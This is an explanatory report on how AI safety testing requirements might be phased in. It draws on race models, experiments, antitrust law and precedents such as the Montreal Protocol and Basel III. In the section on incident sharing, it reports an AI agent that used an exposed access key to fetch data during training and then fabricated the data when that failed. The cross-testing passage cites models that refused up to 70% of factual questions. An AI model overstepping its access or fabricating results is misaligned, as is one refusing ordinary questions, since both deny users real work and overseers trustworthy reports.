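Players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when two players who always chose it would expect to earn about a ninth as much as two who always chose safe development. The rules made a single unsafe choice especially attractive. In a nine-round race where the chance of a setback could reach 90%, a player who chose unsafe development in just one round would beat an always-safe rival by half a step. That player would face only a 10% chance of a setback and would expect to earn about 99 units.

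The experiment didn't support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. They expected safer choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, to predict their choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players made unsafe choices more often in that version, but the difference was not significant after controlling for their backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The versions were also run at different times and with different mixes of nationalities, which makes the comparison less reliable.

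They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. After a rival chose unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were roughly twice as high. The link was weaker in an analysis that allowed for some pairs taking more risks throughout (p = 0.057).

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. In one analysis, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen safe development. Without players' first-round choices in the analysis, the association was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't show that one round's choice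 caused the next.

It is therefore reasonable to expect some developers to cut safety because they have fallen behind, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. It is better evidence that one developer's breach encourages another, though the participants were playing for a few pounds, each against a single rival, with no risk to anyone else.

### When the lead changes hands

A phase-in can change how far ahead one developer is. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, holds it for the required 5 days, and releases it on 6 March. On 8 March the required hold rises to 10 days. A rival finishes a similar model on 10 March and can't release it until 20 March. The rival finished nine days later but releases 14 days later because of the longer hold. With a 30-day hold from the start, the gap would have stayed at nine days.

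If falling behind tempts developers to cheat, each increase in stringency creates the greatest risk of cheating by whichever developer is about to release a model. If the lead changed hands often, every developer would be in that position at some point. Basing increases on the number of models each developer has released would avoid the problem with fixed dates, but would put a heavier burden on developers that release more often. Basing them on what a model can do would hold similar models for the same length of time, whichever developer made them.

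Full stringency from the start has a different weakness. It could tempt more developers to skip the hold, because skipping a longer hold lets a developer catch up from further behind. A developer 20 days behind could skip a 30-day hold and release 10 days before a compliant rival. Skipping a 5-day hold would still leave it 15 days behind, so a light start tempts only developers in a close race.

These are inferences, since neither the race model nor the experiment has a safety requirement that rises over time. They suggest checking compliance most closely just after the requirement rises, when one visible breach could lead other developers to breach it too.

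### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A light first step could also backfire for reasons other than competition. Many AI products combine the work of a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Either company can leave safety to the other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. In their model, the general-purpose company invests in safety first, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue.

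Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 10 points, and each company loses points equal to the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, the specialist stops at 5 units, because a sixth would earn it 10 points and lose it 11. The general-purpose company does the same, so the product ends up with 10 units.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell products with at least 8 units of safety. The general-purpose company knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing. The specialist adds all 8, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. A higher minimum placed on both companies makes the product safer.

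| Rule | Units the general-purpose company adds | Units the specialist adds | Final safety | General-purpose company's points | Specialist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Final product must have 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| General-purpose model must have 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 74 | 85 |
| General-purpose model must have 6 and final product 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

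Under the last rule, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each unit of safety brings revenue to both, but each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds, so without the rule neither adds as much as would be best for them together. With the rule, the general-purpose company can count on the specialist to do its share.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire for a wide range of costs like these, assuming that both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation and that penalties for breaking the rule are strict. In their model, a rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. A rule that binds the specialist alone or both companies can backfire, but one that binds only the general-purpose company cannot.

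The model does not include a phase-in schedule, so applying it to one is an inference. A first step at or below current practice is the kind of minimum that can backfire. If the regulator in the example required 8 units in the first year and did not bind the general-purpose company until the second, the product could become less safe for a year. The regulator could avoid this by starting above current practice or by binding the general-purpose company first.

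This mechanism depends on two companies working on the same product, so four rival developers that each test their own models can't leave the work to one another in this way.

### More competitors and more speed

The number of rivals also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed and AGI becomes more dangerous.

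When the model includes enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race. A firm that drops out therefore loses its chance of winning but still faces the danger.

This gives firms a selfish reason to want common rules, since a rule that slows everyone reduces the pressure to cut safety. One firm may also benefit from committing alone. According to the University of Chicago, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Han and colleagues' model, the safe team loses the race. Part of the difference may be that firms in the newer model can adjust their speed by degrees and are harmed by a catastrophe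 that someone else causes.

The model has no stringency schedule either. But if developers want a standard because it relieves the pressure to hurry, a 5-day hold may give them little relief. A believable commitment to lengthen the hold to 30 days could give them more if rivals slow down in anticipation. Rivals might instead rush to release models before the longer holds begin.

Financial help for compliance can also have mixed effects. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but when there are many firms, they make AGI more dangerous. A subsidy that developers could spend on anything would therefore be a risky way to ease them into a standard when many are competing. Paying directly for independent testing would make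 it harder for them to use the money to speed up development.

### Developers outside the agreement

If three developers agree to hold every model for 30 days and a fourth never signs, the fourth gets a head start without breaking a promise. Han and colleagues include this possibility in their work on voluntary commitments, in which two teams can agree before each race to work safely. If one team breaks the agreement, either the other team or an outside institution can slow it down, though the other team also slows itself by doing so. A team that refuses to sign faces no penalty for working unsafely.

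In the model, safe work is best for both teams in the middle range of risk, but competition would normally select unsafe work. In part of this range, teams that sign the agreement, comply with it and punish cheats come to dominate. These teams work unsafely whenever their rival refuses to sign, so an outsider can't exploit them. At low risk, unsafe teams that stay outside the agreement do better. If punishing others slows the punisher too much, some teams survive by signing and cheating.

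This defence is harder to use with four developers. If three signatories stop testing because a fourth refuses to join, they protect their competitive position, but the public loses 90 days of testing on their next three models. They would do less damage by making the outsider's position less attractive. Han and colleagues find that rewards for safe teams can encourage safe work without the drawbacks of punishment. Rewards might include sharing knowledge or staff with developers that comply. A law that covers everyone selling in a large market would do more, although it might not reach a developer that sells elsewhere.

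A lower first step might also persuade an outsider to join. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum essay, recommends that rival countries set achievable, progressively stronger milestones for cooperation on AI. But if the later steps are binding, a developer that signs at 5 days has also agreed to 30. Such a phase-in will therefore mainly attract developers that object to starting at 30 days, perhaps because they haven't yet hired enough testers. A developer that objects to 30 days in principle will sign only if it expects to leave or to get the later steps cancelled.

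Signatories must also decide how long they can tolerate a developer outside the agreement. If they keep working on the next model during each 30-day hold, they stay 30 days behind in the market rather than falling further behind with every model. The damage grows if the outsider wins customers by releasing first and spends the extra revenue on faster development.

### Who can afford to comply

Some developers that want to comply may be less able to afford it than others. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year regardless of how many customers a company has. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Han and colleagues also warn that heavy regulation can shut out start-ups and leave a few large companies controlling the market. A large developer may support a strict standard partly because it would reduce competition.

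A gradual start helps small companies that enter early, but it can favour established companies over later entrants. If the standard rises over five calendar years, a company that releases its first model in the sixth must meet the full requirement immediately, while established companies have had five years to prepare.

The regulator could give each newcomer its own phase-in, but a powerful model from a new company may be as dangerous as one from an established company. Exempting start-ups altogether, as Hassabis proposes, creates the same problem if one of them builds a frontier model. A large developer might also release a model through a new subsidiary to get a new phase-in. A limit based on what the model can do would be harder to exploit than one based on the company's age or size.

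Making entry easier isn't always good for safety either, since more rivals make the race more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. But having fewer companies would usually raise prices and give private companies more power. To encourage newcomers without lowering standards, a regulator could pay for their testing and still require the full 30 days. This would remove most of the cost disadvantage in the example, though a small company might still struggle to survive a month without revenue from its only product.

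## How much should developers know about one another's work and compliance?

Developers need to know whether their rivals are complying, but it can be dangerous for them to know how close those rivals are to finishing their next models. Developers who comply only if others do will stop if they can't tell whether others are complying, and news that a race is close can tempt developers to cut back on safety. Sharing safety methods and incident reports is mostly helpful, and US competition officials seem willing to accept it, though they are warier of agreements about release dates. An independent auditor could confirm that developers are complying without revealing their progress.

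### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it wins and succeeds, and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much it minds losing.

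Suppose there are four teams, the maximum capability is 4, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give these chances of disaster.

| Capabilities of the two strongest teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 3.4 | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| 3.6 and 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 0% | 20% | 39% |

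When no team has any information, each has a 25% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises that chance to about 27.5%, but if it wins, its project succeeds only nine times in ten. The team's overall chance of a successful win falls slightly, so no team cuts safety.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the less capable it is. In this example, each team sets its safety level at a quarter of its capability, so a winner with a capability of 3.6 chooses a safety level of 0.9.

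When all teams know everything about one another, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could then win by choosing a level just under 0.3, which would give it a nearly 30% chance of success instead of certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1.2, it can be completely safe, because the second team couldn't catch up even by dropping all precautions.

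Public information therefore removes the risk when the leader is far ahead and greatly increases it when the race is close. Close races are common with four teams. In this example, the lead is less than 1 point about 68% of the time.

If the maximum capability is 8 instead of 4, skill matters more relative to cutting safety. The average risk falls to about 1% when each team knows only its own capability, but is still 22% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With private information, a risky winner is likely only if all four teams are weak, whereas with public information it is enough for the top two to be close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when teams don't much mind losing and skill matters little.

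### When openness is safer

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two countries. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance usually wins it. If one side leads by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 10.

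In the paper's main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and m measures how decisive the race is. Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. In a less decisive race, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so knowing that they are close does less harm. Public information also stops a side that is hopelessly behind from taking pointless risks.

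Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But it can also start a rush, as it did in the space race. President Eisenhower gave the US satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the model might work, but they don't test it, because each country had many other reasons for what it did.

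It isn't clear how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But a developer that releases a model second can still sell it and may be first with the next one. Developers can already try out one another's released models, and if the leaders are close, it is probably safer not to give them any extra information about unreleased ones.

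A testing standard could accidentally reveal a developer's progress to its rivals. If developers had to announce the start of each 30-day hold before release, a rival with a nearly finished model would learn that it had 30 days to release first, and might skip its own hold to do so. But if holds are entirely secret, nobody else can tell whether a developer completed one.

### Why developers need to see compliance

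Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has held a finished model for 30 days before releasing it. If a developer releases a model on 30 June, it may have finished the model on 31 May or on 29 June. Rivals have to guess which, and those who comply only when others do will shorten their own holds if they suspect a violation, even if everyone has complied so far.

Wrong information can do the same damage. Suppose an inspector wrongly reports a breach in 5% of cases where a developer complied. If four developers each comply with six models in a row, there is a 71% chance that the inspector will falsely accuse at least one of them. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 21%. Inspectors can also miss breaches. In the prisoner's dilemma from the four-developer example, a fine of 2 points outweighs the 1-point gain from early release. But if inspectors catch only 40% of breaches, the expected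 fine is 0.8 points, and developers again gain by cheating.

Experimental results are mixed on how much detail people need about one another's contributions. In *Levels of Information and Contributions to Public Goods* (1991), Jane Sell and Rick Wilson found that people gave more when they could see each member's contribution than when they saw only the group's total. Joachim Weimann's *Individual behaviour in a free riding experiment* (1994) found no such benefit. Seeing individual contributions lets people identify a free rider, but they can do little about it if their only possible response is to give less themselves, which also hurts the members who cooperated.

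Cooperation also depends on whether people see what others contributed or what others earned. Nikos Nikiforakis tested this in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (2010). Players could pay to punish one another, and some groups saw each member's contribution while others saw each member's earnings. The incentives were the same, but groups that saw earnings cooperated significantly less. Nikiforakis suggests that the type of feedback influenced how much each group came to expect from its members.

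Suppose that in the four-player game described at the beginning, three players give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing. A list of contributions (20, 20, 20 and 0) draws attention to the fourth player's shortfall, while a list of earnings (24, 24, 24 and 44) makes the same player look the most successful.

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, reports a similar effect in experimental markets where players acted as firms and chose how much to produce. Players competed harder when they had more information about other firms' output and profits, partly because some copied the most successful firm. Every firm in such a market sells at the same price, so the firm that produces the most usually earns the most, and copying it pushes everyone's output up. Customers benefit from the extra output, but safety would suffer if developers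 copied a competitor that had gained the most customers by skipping its hold.

A compliance report should show whether each developer met the standard, without comparing their sales or market shares. Developers will still see a successful early release in the news, which is one reason to make the penalty for releasing early large enough to remove the profit.

### What early rounds can add

A phase-in gives developers time to build a compliance record before the standard becomes hard to meet. That early record does little to predict who will accept a 30-day hold, but it can show whether the inspections work. For example, two auditors might separately check the same 12 releases and disagree about three because they count different things as testing. The developers can then settle on one definition of testing while the hold is still 5 days, when a mistaken accusation is less likely to end the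 agreement.

A gradual phase-in builds trust only if developers can see one another's audit results. If the auditor keeps them confidential for the first two years, developers will reach the 30-day stage with little more evidence about one another than they had at the start. The public will have given up some testing in the early rounds for little gain in trust between developers.

Letting developers see one another's results can also cause breaches to spread. In the race experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that players also responded to who was ahead, but they didn't test versions that showed only the rival's choices or only who was ahead, so the experiment can't show whether players would have been safer seeing only their rival's choices. Hiding breaches from developers seems a poor solution,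 since they may find out anyway and then trust the auditor less. It would be better to announce the breach and its penalty together, so that rivals learn that the developer didn't gain from cheating.

### Sharing safety methods and incidents

Safety methods are easier to share than news about progress. If a new test costs $4 million to develop, four developers would spend $16 million creating their own versions but only $4 million, or $1 million each, if they shared one. Sharing methods in the early rounds of a phase-in could make the later rounds cheaper, though each developer may wait for someone else to develop them.

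Better safety methods don't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which competitors may respond to safer methods by taking more risks elsewhere. A developer that could find most faults in 10 days might use the time it saved to release an extra AI model. A testing requirement would limit this, provided it didn't shrink every time testing improved.

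Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself, because a side that breaks it loses what the other was giving. Developers could likewise share their best safety tools only with companies that comply with the standard. But companies that don't comply would then have worse safety tools, and an accident at one of them could hurt everyone.

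Developers already share some safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. The members share this only with one another, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much they share or whether it helps.

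OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes. Rivals may therefore notice problems that a developer's own tests miss, and they have a commercial reason to search for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, so it helps if each can see and respond to the other's results.

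*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each would get access to the other's commercially available models and promise not to keep the data it collected, though the terms could still change. These limits would protect both companies' secrets, because neither would see an unreleased model. But for the same reason, the tests couldn't show whether either company had held its next model for 30 days.

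Incident reports can help other developers look for the same problem. For example, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its AI agents tried to retrieve data during training with an exposed access key, then made the data up when that failed. A rival that reads this can search its own training records for fabricated data, but it learns very little about how advanced OpenAI's next model is.

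Developers may hesitate to report incidents that could get them into trouble. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Soon afterwards, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The demand may have been justified, but a company that expects an investigation has less reason to write a frank report for its rivals. A regulator could reduce this problem by reducing penalties for prompt reporting and increasing them for concealment.

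### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because companies often use them to raise prices or keep others out of the market. US courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs how each agreement helps and harms competition.

Sharing technical safety information is probably lawful in the United States. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that information about incidents, model weaknesses and defenses against misuse is similar to information about cyber threats. Information about prices, customers, costs and strategic plans is legally riskier to share, because rivals could use it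 to avoid competing.

Agreements about the pace of development are much less certain. According to Mondaq, each company can slow its own work for safety reasons, but a joint slowdown may raise greater concerns, as may discussions of capabilities, training investment and release dates. If four developers agreed to hold every model for 30 days, they would be agreeing on release timing. Phasing in the hold, starting at 5 days, wouldn't avoid the problem, because even the shorter hold would coordinate their releases. A law requiring the hold would be safer for them, because each could comply separately without an agreement.

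A voluntary agreement may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this decision arguably prevents officials from excusing harm to competition on the grounds that an agreement improves safety.

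Developers disagree about whether they need special permission to work together on safety. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* describes Anthropic's proposal for a limited waiver covering safety. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

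Officials have been sceptical of exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's competition work, was friendlier and offered to meet any developer with concerns. The department was considering new guidance in September 2026.

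The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted competition experts for its November article. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan. According to *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026), the department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026 and on 5 August withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A developer therefore can't assume that a letter will protect it for the whole phase-in.

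Official guidance also doesn't stop private lawsuits, though courts may find it persuasive. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the lawsuit fails, defending against it costs money, and the risk of being sued could discourage developers from discussing a common hold.

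### What an auditor could share

An independent auditor could see both progress and compliance, then tell rivals only about compliance. The division might look like this.

| Subject | What the auditor sees | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hold | When the developer finished and released the model | Whether it met the requirement, on the day of release |
| Quality of testing | Test plans, records and results | Whether the tests met the standard, on the day of release |
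| Safety incidents | The full record | The cause and the remedy, as soon as the information could protect others |
| Unreleased models | Only what the auditor needs to apply the standard | Nothing |

Other developers lose little if the auditor waits until the day of release to report on a rival's hold, since they can't know before then whether the rival will complete it. Waiting also keeps the start of the hold secret. A yes or no reveals less than the exact number of days. If the auditor reported that a developer had held its model for 47 days, rivals could work out when the model was finished and estimate when the next one might arrive. But a yes or no also hides voluntary extra testing, which developers who cooperate when others do might have matched. The auditor could publish the exact figures a year later, when they would reveal less about current work.

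If a standard has capability triggers, such as 10 days of testing for ordinary models and 30 for more capable ones, telling rivals which requirement applies to an unreleased model would reveal roughly how capable it is. The auditor should also keep the applicable requirement secret until the model is released.

In a group this small, averages can reveal a lot about individual developers. If the auditor reports that four developers tested their latest models for an average of 25 days, a developer that tested for 30 days can work out that the other three averaged about 23. If three of the four compared figures, they could work out the fourth's. Incident reports may also identify a developer by describing a tool that only one company uses, so the auditor might have to leave out some technical details that would help other developers.

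Sharing less commercial information should also reduce the legal risk. Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. An auditor can help with the exchanges, but it can't make an illegal agreement on release dates lawful.

Outside evaluators may soon have some of the access they need. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving them permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But if one organisation evaluated all four developers, a leak from it could reveal everyone's progress at once. The organisation could reduce that risk by giving each developer a separate team of inspectors and letting the teams share only their compliance findings. A few people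 would still need to compare the teams' work, because developers won't trust the results if one team is stricter than another.

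## What happened when other industries phased in common standards?

Gradual standards worked well for ozone-depleting chemicals and for bank capital. A demanding standard for car exhaust led to new technology, though carmakers met it years late. In all three cases, governments could make noncompliance expensive. A voluntary programme in the US chemical industry had no penalties in practice, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. These cases are better evidence for the importance of enforcement than for either schedule, because no industry tried both.

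| | Montreal Protocol | Basel III | 1970 Clean Air Act | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | No more CFCs than in 1986 | Capital of 3.5% | 90% cut in exhaust pollutants | Codes of practice without emission limits |
| Final level | 50% cut, later changed to zero | Capital of 7% | The same 90% cut | None |
| Schedule | 1989 to 1998, later 1989 to 1996 | 2013 to 2019 | 1975 and 1976 car models | Each company's own pace |
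| Enforcer | Governments, with trade bans against outsiders | National bank regulators | US Environmental Protection Agency | A trade association that expelled nobody |
| Did the dates hold? | Governments brought them forward | Mostly, but not for the final parts | No, they slipped by five years or more | There were none |
| Measured result | Emissions fell by over 80% from 1988 to 2010 | Large banks reached 7% by the end of 2015 | New cars met two of the three limits in the early 1980s | Members improved no faster than non-members |

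### Ozone: a schedule that sped up

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, insulating foam and solvents, destroy the ozone layer. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) first capped each country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998.

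Governments replaced this schedule twice before its first cut took effect. The table shows how much a developed country could consume under each version, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Version | 1994 | 1996 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 1990 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1992 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The 1990 text, reprinted in a Marine Mammal Commission compendium, dropped the small cut due in 1993 but brought the 50% cut forward to 1995. From 1994 to 2000, the original schedule would have let a country consume a total of almost five times what it consumed in 1986. The 1992 version reduced that total to half of its 1986 consumption, apart from a few essential uses.

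These revisions were necessary because, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, the 1987 and 1990 rules would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, even if every country had obeyed them. Projections showed a long-term decline only with the 1992 changes. Perfect compliance with the first schedule would therefore have been another case of countries obeying a shallow agreement.

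Two rules in the original treaty made it easier to tighten. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of their CFC consumption, voted to stop it. Two thirds of the members, if they represented at least half of consumption, could also vote to deepen the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and their decision bound everyone. Members had to review the rules in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. Governments could therefore plan around a published schedule and change it when they learned more.

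### Latecomers and outsiders

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the listed chemicals per person each year to delay each step by ten years. In the amended text, their CFC deadline is 2010, compared with 1996 for developed countries. They had to stay below 0.3 kg per person during the delay, so a country of 50 million people could not consume more than 15,000 tonnes a year. A limit on what their models can do would serve the same purpose for small AI companies that get extra time.

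The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, though non-members could be exempted if they showed they met its limits. From 1993, a member also couldn't subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption. If it produced 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member, all 100 counted towards its limit. According to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*, the trade rules stopped companies from moving their factories to non-member countries and exporting back to members.

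The nearest equivalent for AI is Hassabis's plan to make passing safety tests a condition of entering the US market. Enforcing this would be harder than stopping a shipment of chemicals, since people can use a model over the internet or download a copy.

### How much did the schedule contribute?

Substitutes made the later cuts affordable, and the treaty seems to have helped produce them. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the Protocol increased research on alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. An earlier working paper with the same title compares CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. This counts against the common view that companies already had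 good substitutes and only needed permission to use them. The early steps may have helped because companies could expect customers for a substitute years before the 50% cut.

It is less clear whether the Montreal Protocol's first steps demanded much from anyone. Sandler and Murdoch argue in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s match what countries would have done without cooperating. They find that national income and two measures of how much each country valued the ozone layer explain most of the variation between countries. Wagner (2009) objects in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* that their emissions data are largely estimates, which overstate the cuts compared with the figures countries reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) reply in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and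 the Montreal Protocol* that policymakers at the time had the same estimates and acted on them. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* instead projects countries' CFC use from their behaviour between 1976 and 1988, and concludes that the treaty did demand more than countries would have done alone.

Even if Sandler and Murdoch are right, their argument applies only to the early cuts. A complete ban by 1996 was a much larger demand, but by then the schedule, the substitutes and the trade rules were all working together, and these studies don't separate their effects. At most, the evidence shows that the lenient start didn't prevent the later ban and probably helped by giving companies a reason to invent.

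AI development resembles CFC production in that a few large companies make most of the product. But a CFC producer could make money from the substitute, while a developer that delays its model by 30 days has nothing to sell in its place. CFCs are also easier to monitor. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No similar measurement can show from a distance that a developer skipped its tests.

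### Banks: early compliance, then delays

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, published the Basel III rules in 2010, after the financial crisis. The rules mainly require banks to hold enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank with €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets needed €3.5 billion of the highest-quality capital in 2013, €4.5 billion in 2015 and €7 billion in 2019, though the largest banks needed more.

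Banks moved much faster than the schedule required. In mid-2011, the large international banks that the Committee monitored were together about €486 billion short of the final level. By the end of 2015 none of them was short, although the schedule still required only 4.5%.

The phase-in deserves only part of the credit. Investors knew the final level from the start and could ask why a bank hadn't reached it, so the easier interim levels gave weak banks little protection. European regulators had also told large banks to reach a separate 9% target by June 2012, and US regulators were testing whether banks could survive a severe recession. The longer schedule may still have helped by letting banks build capital from profits, whereas a sudden requirement might have made them cut lending.

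The penalties also rise in steps. The top 2.5 percentage points of the 7% form a buffer, and a bank that falls into it can stay open but must limit dividends and bonuses. Under the final rules, a bank with 6% capital must keep at least 60% of its profits, and a bank just above 4.5% must keep all of them. Regulators therefore don't have to choose between closing a bank and ignoring a small shortfall.

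The last parts of Basel III have gone less smoothly. In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit how far banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Banks were to start in 2022 and reach the full limit in 2027. The Committee postponed this by a year during the pandemic, and governments then delayed it further. The European Union applied most of the package in January 2025 but put off the rules on trading risk, and the United Kingdom moved its start to 2027. US regulators proposed a strict version in 2023 but, after banks campaigned against it, said in 2024 that they would soften it.

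Memories of the crisis had faded by then, which may explain some of the difference, but the decision rules also differed. The Basel Committee can't make law, so its standards have no force in a country until that country writes them into its own rules, and each country can wait for the others. Under the ozone treaty, the next cut happened unless a large majority stopped it. An AI standard would be harder to postpone if its final step were already law and took effect by default.

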